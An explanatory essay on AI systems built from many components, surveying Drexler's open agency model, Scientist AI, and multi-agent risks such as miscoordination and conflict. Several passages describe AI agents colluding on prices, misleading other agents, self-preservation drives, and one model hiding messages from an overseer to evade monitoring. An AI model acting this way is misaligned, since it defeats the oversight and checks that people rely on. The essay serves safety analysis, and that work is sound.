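# Powerful non-unitary AI systems: the risks to society and how to keep safety high

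## What a non-unitary AI system is

A non-unitary AI system consists of separable components that interact. A component may be a language model, a software tool or a person in a fixed role, and some or none of the components may themselves be agents. A unitary agent is one that cannot in practice be divided, such as a single model pursuing a goal by itself. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas (2024) argued in *Decomposing Agency* that people tend to imagine advanced AI by starting from a very clever human and adjusting the picture, so they carry over the assumption that an AI agent will be indivisible.

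Humans are unitary in this sense. Countries are not, but their most important components are people, who are themselves unitary. AI developers don't have to build systems out of unitary agents. They can separate the component that plans from the component that acts, and they can build components that perform some of the functions of an agent without being agents themselves.

The distinction matters for safety because most safety methods are designed for a single agent. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, makes this point about many techniques, including training on human feedback and monitoring a model's written reasoning. An institution that builds one powerful model can test it, correct it and add safeguards before release. If the system is instead a dozen models joined by software, some of them belonging to other companies,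 it is much less clear what to test or who is responsible for testing it.

### Four features of an agent

There is no generally accepted formal definition of an agent. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas use an informal test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, under which something is an agent if people can predict it more easily by treating it as having beliefs and desires that guide its actions. Cats and countries both pass this test. A commenter on their essay offered a stricter test from active inference, a mathematical theory of how living things persist. Under that test, an agent is anything that maintains a boundary between itself and its surroundings, which requires the ability to observe and learn. Another commenter objected that a bacterium in a perfectly uniform environment would keep its boundary while evolution removed any machinery for learning. The informal test is vaguer, but it is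 enough for what follows.

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas expect an agent to have four features, which they illustrate with someone who would like a cup of tea. The person's *goal* is to have tea. Their hands and legs give them *implementation capacity*, the ability to act in the world. Their *situational awareness* is knowing where they are, where the kettle is and what making tea involves. Their *planning capacity* is the ability to choose actions that further the goal, given the actions available and their understanding of the situation. In this case, they use it to decide to go downstairs and put the kettle on.

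Cotton-Barratt and Douglas claim only that the four features can be separated, so that an agent could have each one in its own component, even if they are intertwined in a person. Planning is the clearest example. They treat a source of planning capacity as a function that takes a description of a situation and a goal, and returns a description of an action that would serve the goal reasonably well. On this account, each request supplies the goal, so the planner needs none of its own. They leave open whether anyone can build a very strong planner that still works this way.

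People already divide agency in this way. Someone who consults a coach or a therapist keeps their own goal, knows the situation and is able to act. They describe the situation to the advisor, who gives them a plan. The coach is a *planning advisor*, and a chatbot can do the same job. An *agentic tool* divides the work differently. A spade provides only implementation capacity, whereas a web designer working to a brief also provides some planning and local knowledge. The designer does not know all the reasons the client wanted a website, but handles the difficulties that come up in making it. A voice assistant told to book a good restaurant for a party with particular dietary needs would also be an agentic tool.

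*Scaffolding* carries the goal, the description of the situation and the plan from one component to the next. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas use the term for the software and data formats that connect components and determine what information passes between them. Engineers often use it more narrowly. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes an agent harness as the software scaffolding around a single model, meaning the loop that repeatedly calls the model, its tools, its guardrails and the management of its context. In either sense, scaffolding determines what information each component has and what it can act on, though it is easy to overlook because it does no reasoning itself.

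### Three forms in use in 2026

Non-unitary systems now come in at least three forms, which differ mainly in who owns the components and who decides what each component does.

A *decomposed agent* has one owner and behaves, from outside, like a single agent. Anthropic's *Advisor tool* is a commercial example. A developer pairs a cheaper model, the executor, with a stronger one, the advisor. The executor works through the task, calling tools and reading the results. When it reaches a hard decision, it sends the advisor an empty request. Anthropic's server then gives the advisor the full transcript so far, including the developer's instructions and every tool result. The advisor has no tools. It writes a plan or a correction, usually 400 to 700 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). The server discards the advisor's reasoning, and the executor continues with the advice added to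 its context.

This is close to the planning-advisor split, but not a pure case, because the executor still plans the routine steps and chooses when to ask for advice. The scaffolding also affects who can read the advice. When the newest Opus model is the advisor, its advice comes back encrypted, so the executor can use it but the developer cannot read it. A developer who wants to see the plan has to choose an older advisor. Robotics has a similar division. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* plans a robot's multi-step tasks and leaves the movements to a separate model, which can be any model of a suitable type.

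In a *managed team*, one owner runs several agents, and a component called an orchestrator splits the task among them. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that Netflix's platform team built to analyse logs from hundreds of software builds. Agents process batches of logs in parallel, and the system reports only recurring problems. Under the current rules in Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, each agent keeps its own conversation history, but all of them share files and login credentials. An agent can delegate only one level down, and at most 25 subagent threads can be open at a time.

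The owner of such a team does not necessarily choose all its members. By default, the lead agent can define new agents when it delegates work, or write a program that runs many agents in phases, and the program starts without an approval step. Developers can turn both options off and allow only agents they have listed. Developers who keep the defaults choose only the lead agent and the limits, and learn from the logs which other agents the system included.

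An *open population* has many owners and nobody who assigns the work. The best-studied case is Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents post and humans may only watch. According to *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026), each agent runs on one or more models its owner chooses, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, and takes its character from files on the owner's installation that the platform cannot read. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted about 185,000 active agents, more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments on Moltbook.

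Both "open" and "many owners" need qualification. According to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents within 72 hours of its launch on 28 January, but researchers at the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 people behind them, and one researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts. The agents also share a source of instructions. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that an agent that installs the Moltbook software fetches a file from the site every 30 minutes and follows its steps, which are to check the feed, perhaps comment, and perhaps post. The file also tells agents to "be the friend who shows up", so some of their apparently spontaneous sociability comes from the file. Whoever controls it can reach the whole population of agents within half an hour.

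The boundaries between these forms are not sharp. In October 2026, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta wants billions of its Muse agents, each serving a different person or business, to work together in one network. Yildirim (2026) noted in *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents* that it was unclear what the collaboration would involve. If Meta builds the network, its agents would serve as many different interests as an open population does, but one company would run the network.

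### A capability that no component has

Tomašev and colleagues use the example of a financial report to show how a team of agents can produce an analysis that none of its members could produce alone. Agent A, the orchestrator, receives the request and delegates data gathering to Agent B, which can search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts key figures from the filings, such as revenue and net income. Agent D, which can run code, uses these figures and the market context to analyse trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. B cannot analyse the trends, D cannot find the filings, and A does neither.

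The example is only an illustration, and it proves less than it may seem to, because the agents mostly lack tools or specialisms that a developer could have given to a single agent. Anthropic's documentation presents the use of specialists as an alternative to "loading a single agent with every capability", and the executor in its advisor tool can search the web and run code in the same turn. So when no component can do a task, the reason may be a limit of the models or only how the developer divided the tools. The second case matters as much for safety as the first, because a reviewer who examined B, C and D separately would find a search agent, a document reader and a code runner, and would have no reason to classify any of them as a financial analyst.

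Tomašev and colleagues take this idea much further. Their patchwork AGI hypothesis is that AI able to do any task humans routinely do would first appear spread across such a network.

### Why people build from parts

The plainest reason to combine models is cost. Most tasks don't need the strongest available model, and Tomašev and colleagues expect businesses to keep choosing cheaper models that are good enough, with some mechanism for sending hard cases to stronger ones. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) gives figures for the models of last April. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, the small model Haiku scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with the large model Opus advising it. With this help, Haiku still scored well below the mid-sized Sonnet but cost 85% less per task. When Opus advised Sonnet on a set of programming problems, Sonnet's score rose by 2.7 percentage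 points and the cost per task fell by 11.9%. However, Sonnet used extended reasoning when it worked alone but not when it had an advisor, and this difference alone could account for some of the saving.

Specialisation is another reason. Scaffolding that builds in knowledge of one field tends to make an agent better in that field and worse in others. Tomašev and colleagues observe that agents in a market therefore tend to develop complementary skills, even if nobody plans it. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that very high capability was more likely to come from many bounded AI services than from one agent.

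Using many agents can also save time. A hundred agents can read a hundred contracts at once, each seeing only its own contract, while a single agent would have to read them one after another.

The components of a non-unitary system must be able to find and understand one another to work together, and shared protocols have made that easier. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol gives agents a standard way to connect to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol gives them one to connect to each other. Tomašev and colleagues suspect that such standards may matter as much as the skill of the individual agents. Networks of agents will remain sparse if connecting them stays difficult, but if it becomes almost effortless, the networks could grow dense and complicated faster than people build safeguards.

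Replacing the model in an AI system still takes work at present. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reported an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of those whose companies had replaced the model in a working system while keeping the application around it, 70% said the change took a few weeks or more of extra engineering, and 13% said it took almost no effort. The model could in principle be changed with one line of code, but the rest of the application had come to depend on how the old model behaved. Separability is a matter of degree, and a diagram that shows components as separate boxes will usually overstate it.

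Dividing work among agents also adds overhead. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* warns that after several handoffs between agents "critical details are often lost or summarized away", and that subagents working one after another use extra tokens without saving time. *The Orchestrator's Tax*, a programmer's account of one session, describes two of four subagents duplicating effort in the same area of a program, while the orchestrator added a lot more overhead by repeatedly checking on their progress. The programmer had no exact figures, so the account is good evidence that this overhead exists but not of how large it is.

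Some of the reasons for dividing a system may also stop applying. Anthropic notes that an advisor helps less as the executor's ability approaches the advisor's, and that harnesses contain assumptions about what a model cannot do that become outdated as models improve. The need for parallel work and the existence of many owners do not depend on a model's weaknesses, so they look more durable.

### When a collection is itself an agent

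A system of many components may or may not be an agent as a whole. The philosopher Christian List, who studies whether firms and states are agents, set out three conditions in an interview with Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*. The collective must represent its environment, have goals, and be able to interact with its environment in pursuit of those goals. A collective that meets all three is a *group agent*. List counts the Roman Catholic Church among the oldest surviving group agents. A crowd flowing through a public space is not a group agent, because the pedestrians have destinations but the crowd as a whole has no goal. It may still have properties that no pedestrian has, such as the lanes and jams that form in it.

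List's conditions closely match the features in the tea example, with planning counted as part of pursuing goals. An executor with its advisor meets these conditions fairly easily, and so does a managed team with a task, shared files and the means to act. Moltbook looks more like the crowd. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that it has statistical regularities much like those of human online communities: a few posts get a very large share of the attention, and interest in each post fades over time. These regularities are not evidence of a common goal. An open population could still contain group agents if some of its members organised themselves well enough.

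### Properties of the whole

A non-unitary system, whether or not it is an agent, can have *system-level properties*, which are properties of the whole that nobody can find by testing each component alone. List's example is a 1990s study by the political scientist Nicholas Miller of students' multiple-choice exams. Miller invented an extra student who gave the class's most common answer to each question. This imaginary student scored far above the real students' average.

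The explanation is Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose voters choose between two possible answers, each voter is right with probability *p*, greater than one half, and their errors are independent. The chance that the majority is right then rises towards certainty as the number of voters grows. With *p* = 0.6, three voters reach the right answer 64.8% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4), and 101 voters about 98% of the time. By contrast, 101 copies that all make the same mistakes would still score 60% when tested one at a time, but their majority would also score 60%. The two groups have identical component test results but very different reliability because of how their components' errors relate to each other.

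System-level properties can be harmful as well as useful. Tomašev and colleagues warn of collective behaviour that cannot be predicted from the known properties of the individual agents, such as collusion and coordination failures. Some engineers already assume that the whole system needs its own test. In its October 2026 guidance, *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production*, Microsoft tells companies to freeze the versions before testing begins and to release the exact multi-agent system they tested. Updating one agent creates an untested system, however good the new agent is.

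That advice suits a company that owns every component and can keep them all unchanged. Moltbook has no such owner, and a lead agent that defines new agents as it works may never assemble the same team twice. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas ended their essay with a list of open problems, and a year later one of them wrote that the essay still contained far more questions than answers. Three of those questions concern society as a whole: what the risks would be if people deployed powerful systems of this form, how society might react to keep safety high, and how feasible it is to restrict the creation of certain kinds of system, given that weak, unaudited ones may matter little if the strongest are open to inspection.

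## The view that AI built from bounded parts is safer

Some researchers think that dividing AI into parts is the best way to make it safe. They would give many systems small tasks, each with limits on time, money and access, and keep the large decisions for people. They would then not have to rely on developers choosing and instilling the right goal in one powerful system. Eric Drexler has done the most to develop this view.

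### Services instead of an agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler objected to picturing a superintelligent system as a mind with a goal of its own. AI developers mostly produce systems that perform tasks for people, such as translating a document or designing a component. He called these tasks services, and developing new services can be one of them. If AI becomes good enough at that, people can order a new system whenever the existing ones fall short, and the collection grows to cover nearly every task. Drexler called this Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS.

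In CAIS, agents are only one kind of product. Drexler expected AI to speed up AI research through separate tools that each automate part of the work, whereas many accounts of runaway progress involve an agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code to become smarter. He did not think relying on separate tools would make progress slow. He expected that by the time anyone built a self-modifying agent, the world would already have superintelligent services. The agent would then add little that people wanted, and they would have powerful tools for containing it.

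The case for safety depends on the tasks being bounded. According to a well-known argument in AI safety, almost any open-ended goal gives an agent a reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, since both help with nearly everything. Drexler accepts this for open-ended goals, but a service with one document to translate and a few seconds to do it has no use for extra computers next week. He argues that stronger optimisation can even make such a service safer, because if developers penalise computing time and side effects, a better optimised system will use less computing time and have fewer side effects. This only works if developers penalise the right things, since a side effect that nobody thought of carries no penalty.

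A collection of services might still act as an agent with a goal, but Drexler argued that it need not, even if every service is a rational agent. Majority voting can illustrate this. Suppose three services vote on three plans. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. The group then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one. Although each service ranks the plans consistently, the group's preferences form a cycle, so no single goal explains its choices. This example falls far short of showing that real collections will lack goals. Drexler left the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour to further study, and critics such as Richard Ngo and Nate Soares doubt that the services would stay separate.

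### The open agency model

Drexler turned this general picture into a procedure in *The Open Agency Model* (2023). He meant it for long projects that need several skills, such as building a factory or developing a drug. He thought a single agent could be efficient and unproblematic for tasks like playing a board game or driving a car.

In the factory example, a company gives the goal and the budget to several generative models, and each returns multiple plans, most of which the company will discard. An agent with its own goal might resist attempts to change that goal, but a model that receives its goal in a prompt has no goal of its own to preserve, and the company can change the goal by writing a different prompt.

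Other models then criticise the plans to catch mistakes and deception. They might look for hidden costs, safety problems, or steps that give someone more control than the project needs. They can do this because the plans exist outside the models that produced them. A planner cannot keep a plan entirely hidden, because whoever carries it out has to be able to follow it. Drexler treats a poor explanation as a good reason to reject a plan.

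People choose among the plans that survive, while AI advisers explain the trade-offs. This keeps the strategic decision away from the systems that proposed the plans. One reader of the article pointed out that a model of human preferences could do the choosing instead, which would be much faster but would remove this protection.

The planner leaves the work to separate agents. An agent that orders steel, for example, has a fixed budget and a deadline, so accumulating money or influence would not help it with the task. Because the planner does not carry out its own plans, it would be harder for it to act on a hidden aim.

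As the work proceeds, independent monitors compare the results with the plan, and people revise the plan. Drexler contrasts this with a single dominant agent, whose makers may have only one chance to set its goals. In an open agency, a bad decision might waste a month's work on the factory, but people would usually have time to correct it.

Drexler stresses that the model describes roles, and that very capable systems could fill any or all of them. His proposal is therefore more ambitious than a plan to keep AI safe by limiting its capabilities. If he is right, a developer can use the best models available and still get a safe result, even if those models only usually do what people intend.

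### Why the critics should differ

A second critic helps to the extent that it catches what the first misses, so Drexler asks for diverse, independent critics rather than simply more of them.

He also thinks diversity makes collusion difficult. If a planner conceals a harm in its plan, every critic that notices the harm has to fail to report it for the plan to succeed. The models would need to share an improper aim, recognise it in each other, and be confident that none of them would report the rest. Drexler's design makes each of these harder. Models with different training are less likely to have the same improper aim. Restricted communication gives them fewer chances to coordinate, and critics that keep no memory of earlier rounds cannot build trust through repeated favours. A commenter on the 2023 article compared the models' position to a prisoner's dilemma with ten or twenty other prisoners,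 all strangers, in which every lie stays in a log that people may later read.

This argument is in some tension with the claim that one model could fill every role. Copies of a model have had the same training, so even with different instructions they will probably share many blind spots, and if one has an improper aim, the others may have it too. An open agency that relies on diversity therefore needs several models that really differ, and different role names are not evidence that they do.

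Another commenter argued that even if every component is mostly well-behaved, all of them do better with a larger budget, so the organisation may drift towards asking for more than its purpose requires. Diversity does not solve this problem, which is familiar in large organisations. Drexler would presumably answer that people set the budgets, but they would do so with advice from the components.

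### What has come true since 2019

Drexler restated the argument in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026), where he describes intelligence as a resource that people can apply, like money or energy. He thinks the fear of AI with a will of its own comes from biology. Every intelligent creature descends from ancestors that survived, so people expect intelligence to come with a drive to survive. Developers select AI models for task performance, and the training objective does not include a model's own survival. Models can reason about self-preservation and behave as though they care about it, but Drexler does not think high capability has to be organised around it.

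Drexler says that AI has developed in the direction he described, with multi-component systems now dominant, orchestration central, and most "agentic" products organising work on particular tasks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees about the general direction. In Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), he credits Drexler with seeing, before ChatGPT, that truly powerful AI would first reach people as a set of interacting services.

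The description of the technology has held up well. The managed teams and advisor tools now on sale are plainly compound systems, but they are less clearly open agencies. In Anthropic's managed teams, the lead agent's programs start without approval by default, so the step in which people choose a plan is missing. The agents on Moltbook fit even less well, since they have no task to finish. Developers have adopted the parts of Drexler's model that make AI more useful, but they have been slower to adopt the parts that would make it safer, on which his case depends.

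Drexler's 2019 report includes a chapter on the "ample risks" that remain with AI services, which could help people build dangerous agents, empower bad actors, and supply addictive products. In 2026 he added deceptive models and systems that exploit flaws in their instructions. He regards all of these as problems for engineering and governance, and thinks none is an inevitable result of capability.

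### Checking a plan against a model of the world

In December 2022, David Dalrymple (known as davidad) proposed a stricter variant of Drexler's model in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. Dalrymple wants a mathematical proof, whereas Drexler relies on critics to judge a plan. People first use AI to help build a formal model of the relevant part of the world, and they state in that model's terms what must not happen. An AI system then searches for a plan that achieves the goal within those limits, and it must supply evidence that a separate program can verify. People examine the result and decide whether to go ahead.

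This design is attractive because nobody has to trust the planner. Finding a proof may take great intelligence, but checking one is mechanical, so a simple program can reject an invalid proof from a highly capable planner, even a deceptive one.

The weakness of Dalrymple's approach is its model of the world. If a plan for a chemical plant relies on a model that leaves out one way a valve can corrode, the plant may leak even if the proof is flawless. The approach moves the safety problem from the planner, which people may not understand, to a model and a list of limits that they can at least read and argue about. That is a large gain for a well-understood machine, but nobody yet knows how to write the model for a plan that affects a whole economy.

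### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build a component that predicts and has no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues call it Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, the ability to act in the world ("affordances") and goals, and that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. Their design removes the goals and, as a precaution, also limits the system to one action, stating a probability.

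An ordinary language model learns by predicting what people write, and Bengio and his co-authors worry that it picks up human drives such as self-preservation. Scientist AI's training data would instead record only that someone wrote a given claim, such as that AI will never surpass humans. The system would have to estimate separately whether the claim is true, treating its truth as one possible cause of the person's writing it. Users could then ask what is true and get a better answer than an imitation of what people would say.

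Scientist AI would learn from a fixed set of data, and its developers would never reward it for what happens after it gives an answer. This is the main difference from training on human feedback, which rewards a model for how its answers affect the people who rate them, so the model may learn to manipulate people. Scientist AI would also keep no memory from one query to the next.

Within a larger system, Scientist AI would mainly serve as a guardrail. When an agent proposes an action, the predictor estimates the probability of harm, and the software blocks the action if the estimate is too high. This works only if the predictor handles uncertainty well. Suppose two theories explain the evidence equally well, but only one predicts that the action will cause a disaster. Ordinary training may lead a network to settle on either theory. Scientist AI should give weight to both and estimate the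 chance of disaster at about one half, which would be high enough to block the action.

A predictor could still turn out to be dangerous by accident. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove an upper limit on the probability of this:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

They sort all the predictors that training could produce into bands of similar accuracy. *R* is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training begins, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that fraction. If *R* is one in a million and *C* is one hundred, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in ten thousand.

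They expect *R* to be tiny because the disasters they have in mind require a predictor to underestimate harm many times in a coordinated way, and random errors are rarely coordinated. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in the training rewards coordinated errors. Both expectations are reasonable, but they rest on arguments rather than measurements, and the proof gives no numbers for a real network. The step that turns ordinary text into the special training data exists only as a list of requirements. The proof also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes.

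The more important limit for non-unitary systems is that the result applies to only one predictor, so even a complete success would show only that one component is safe. Bengio and colleagues leave for later work whether several interacting predictors would be safe, and they do not cover the safety of agents that developers build on top of a predictor.

Nobody has a finished Scientist AI yet. Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop it, with $40 million from philanthropists, and the work was still under way in November 2026, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

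### Plans without ulterior motives

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas hope for something similar from a planning component. People worry that human advisers may steer clients towards whatever suits the adviser, but people can also plan for goals they do not have. A homeowner can work out how a burglar would get into the house without any wish to burgle it. If an AI planner could always set its own aims aside in this way, developers could use its plans without worrying about what those aims were. They could also examine the planner separately from the components that hold the goal and carry out the actions, and perhaps require each component to meet a demanding standard.

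They do not promise that this will work, and they pose the safety benefits mostly as questions, such as whether separation would make components easier to scrutinise. It may be difficult to build a planner strong enough to be useful for any purpose without it acquiring some goal-directed tendency during development. A developer could also insert an ulterior motive deliberately, and customers would have reason to suspect it. They are less worried about milder biases. A friend who would never suggest breaking the law gives slightly limited advice, but that limit is unlikely to lead the friend to seek power.

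### A planner that serves anyone

If all of this succeeds and someone builds a brilliant planner with no goals of its own, it will plan for whoever is using it. The danger of the AI disobeying would be gone, but it would have no reason to object to a user's aims, so people could still use it to do harm.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that a user could ask Scientist AI to help design a biological weapon or to produce propaganda aimed at particular voters. A user could also turn it into an agent by writing software that repeatedly asks it what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carries out the answer, and reports back the result. The system as a whole would then have a goal chosen by the user, even though the predictor still had none.

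A related worry is that power will become concentrated, because if only a few companies can afford the strongest models, those companies will own the best planners. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas ask whether cheap, divisible agency would favour institutions, which, unlike individuals, can add planning and labour in separate pieces. One of them notes in *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* that Drexler says little about economic concentration, or about what happens when people want agents anyway.

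The defenders reply first that a planner without goals can still have limits, such as never suggesting anything illegal. Bengio and his co-authors would use a second copy of Scientist AI as a guardrail. It would examine each question and answer, and withhold any answer that carried too high a risk of harm. This could stop an ordinary customer from getting harmful answers. It does much less against the company that runs the system or a thief who has copied the model, because either can switch the guardrail off. The guardrail must also be at least as capable as the AI it guards, so it will not be cheap. Bengio and his co-authors accept that technical measures cannot solve the problem alone, and they also call for legislation and international treaties.

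Drexler also replies that AI could weaken the motive for conflict by increasing the world's resources so much that fighting over shares would be a bad bet. He assumes that each doubling of resources is worth about as much as the last, which makes value logarithmic. Suppose total resources could grow a thousandfold, and a country that would otherwise keep half of them considers gambling to take 90%. The growth is worth ln 1000, or about 6.9 units, and raising the country's share from 50% to 90% adds ln 1.8, or about 0.6. If losing would leave the country with only what it has today, it should gamble only if its chance of winning is at least 92% (6.9 ÷ 7.5).

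This is a good argument against reckless competition for wealth. It is a weaker argument against seeking control over others, because economic growth does not give everyone more control over everyone else. Drexler recognises that abundance alone would not make anyone secure, and he relies on inspection and large-scale defensive systems for security.

The risk of misuse does not favour unitary agents, however, because a single powerful agent that obeyed its owner would be at least as useful to a dictator. The only kind of AI that might resist misuse better is one with firm values of its own, which would refuse some orders from anybody, and its developers would have to get those values right. Misuse is a reason to doubt that safe components would be enough, but it does little to weaken the case for preferring them.

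### Favouring, funding or requiring inspectable designs

Drexler writes mainly about which designs are possible and leaves most of the policy to others, but some policies follow fairly naturally from the view. Governments could favour inspectable designs when buying AI systems, fund research into such designs, or require them for dangerous uses.

Bengio and his co-authors give the best reason for funding safer designs. They think competition is pushing companies and countries towards ever more autonomous agents, and that only global coordination can stop this. Countries would find it easier to agree on limits if they could get most of the benefits of AI in a safer way. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas similarly suggest that people might collectively avoid some designs, especially if good alternatives are readily available. On this reasoning, public money spent on a working Scientist AI or a practical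 open agency would also make later restrictions easier to accept.

A requirement must specify something an inspector can check. Under the open agency model, this could be readable plans, a planner separate from the components that act, fixed budgets for each task, or a record of who approved what. Some current products would fail such checks, including Anthropic's advisor tool when it returns encrypted advice. Inspectors would also have to look beyond individual components. *AI Safety* (2026) describes Scientist AI as one part of a larger system of assurance. If an agent proposes to install a software patch, the predictor forecasts the consequences, and independent verification and operational controls provide the rest of the protection.

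Such designs will probably cost more to run. One commenter on Drexler's 2023 article guessed that an open agency would need ten to twenty times as much computing for each task, and argued that companies would pay for it wherever a mistake could bankrupt them. If the guess is even roughly right, companies will adopt the full procedure where they would bear the losses from a failure, but will probably adopt it only if the law requires it where other people would bear them.

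## The view that the danger lies in how AI systems interact

An open agency organises AI systems inside one company or government department. Other researchers worry more about what happens between organisations, as AI agents with different owners begin to trade, negotiate and compete. They think society could suffer serious harm even if every agent did what its owner wanted, because the harm would come from how the agents affect one another. They want people to design rules for the environment the agents share, as well as make each agent safe.

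### Why aligned agents are not enough

In AI safety, an agent is *aligned* if it acts on the values and preferences of the person or organisation it works for. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how aligned agents can still cause problems collectively. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user could choose later and cancel the rest. If everyone's assistant did this, most people would find every restaurant fully booked, and the restaurants would have empty tables that evening. Testing an assistant on its own would not reveal the problem, because each one serves its user well.

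Groups of agents can also acquire habits that no member has. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes an experiment in which populations of language-model agents were paired up and rewarded for choosing the same name as their partner. The populations settled on shared names by themselves, and a population could develop a strong preference for one name even when no agent showed that preference individually. A preference for a name is harmless, but Baronchelli expects agents to settle on prices and standard contract terms in much the same way. Nobody would have authorised the terms that came to prevail across all the deals, because people authorise their agents only to make particular ones.

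Campedelli (2025) concludes in *A Criminology of Machines* that interactions between machines are becoming common enough that criminologists have to start considering them.

The argument also raises doubts about the case for bounded parts. Drexler's planners and critics protect people only if they do not collude, and he thought that different training and restricted communication would prevent collusion. Hammond and colleagues reply that very few studies have examined how well such schemes resist it. They cite an experiment in which one model hid a message in ordinary-looking text for another model to decode, while an equally capable overseer read everything. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26% of the time. A company that logs every exchange between its system's components could therefore still miss some of what they communicate.

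### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by what the agents are trying to achieve and whether people want them to cooperate. *Miscoordination* occurs when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. *Conflict* occurs when agents with different but overlapping goals fail to cooperate, so that they miss an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. *Collusion* occurs when agents cooperate in ways people do not want, usually at someone else's expense.

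In one experiment on miscoordination, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to follow the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another to follow an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Either rule works if every driver follows it, but the two are incompatible, and the models together failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated traffic scenes. Models without this training failed in only 2 of 40.

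Hammond and colleagues illustrate conflict with GovSim, a test in which groups of agents share a resource such as a lake full of fish. Each agent gains by catching more, but the stock collapses if they all do. Of the 15 language models tested, even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. In dilemmas of this kind, one agent's overfishing often leads the others to take more while they still can. Hammond and colleagues put lawsuits, trade wars and military escalation in the same category.

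The example of collusion comes from German petrol stations, which began adopting software in 2017 that adjusted their prices to competitors' prices, the weather and other data. Profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two sellers, and by 9% across all markets with more than one seller. These results strongly suggest that the programs had learned to keep prices high together. Baronchelli notes that other researchers have since found the same behaviour in simulated markets where language models set the prices. Small changes to harmless-looking wording in the models' instructions affected how far prices rose.

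Of these problems, better models will probably help only with miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues expect it to decline as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another, so a driving test on GPT-3.5 is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. Conflict and collusion may get worse with capability, because in both cases the agents' goals are at odds with what people want from the group, and more capable agents pursue their goals more effectively.

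### Seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues also identify seven "risk factors", which are mechanisms that can produce these failures. Several can operate in one crisis. For example, hidden information might start a dispute, feedback loops might escalate it, and a lack of trust might then prevent a settlement. The examples in the table are theirs, except the last, which comes from *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026).

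| Risk factor | How it leads to harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something that another needs, and gains by hiding or distorting it | A trading agent in a simulation learned to mislead others by manipulating a financial benchmark |
| Network effects | Errors grow as agents pass information along, and agents built on the same model fail together | GPT-3.5 rewrote news articles eight times, and the share of factual questions it could answer from them fell from about 96% to under 60% |
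| Selection pressures | Traits that help an agent win will spread, even if they harm others | Training against rivals could favour deceptive or aggressive agents |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to each other's reactions faster than people can intervene | The US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes during the 2010 Flash Crash |
| Commitment and trust | Agents that cannot make credible promises miss good agreements, while unbreakable commitments can lock in a mistake | The Soviet Union built the "Dead Hand" system to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders could no longer order one |
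| Emergent agency | A group acquires a goal or an ability that none of its members has | Moderation bots that each try to increase engagement could together shift the politics of a site's users |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers divide work among many agents, or use one agent to reach the others | Coordinated AI personas could manipulate opinion across a whole population |

The evidence behind these rows varies a lot. The Flash Crash happened, although later research concluded that high-frequency trading programs worsened it but did not cause it. The influence swarms are a forecast. UBC Computer Science's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* (2026) describes them as a next generation of personas that could imitate human social behaviour and adapt in real time as they infiltrate online groups.

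Emergent agency had the weakest support in 2025. Hammond and colleagues called their discussion of it speculative and knew of no case among advanced agents that posed an obvious risk. Baronchelli, in *AI*, has since interpreted the behaviour of a group of OpenAI agents in 2026 as a form of collective cognition.

### Selection against careful agents

Selection pressure would turn a few badly behaved agents into a problem for the whole population. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) illustrates this with a hundred fishing boats that hear over the radio of whales ahead. Ninety boats turn back, some because their captains do not want to hurt the whales and others because they fear a fine. The other ten carry on and return with a catch, while the ninety have none. The example suggests that fewer boats would turn back next time.

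Human captains have reputations to protect and laws to obey, which often makes restraint worthwhile. Bariach and Law argue that AI agents have no such "social fabric" yet. If an owner's well-behaved agent keeps losing to less scrupulous ones, the owner has a reason to replace it.

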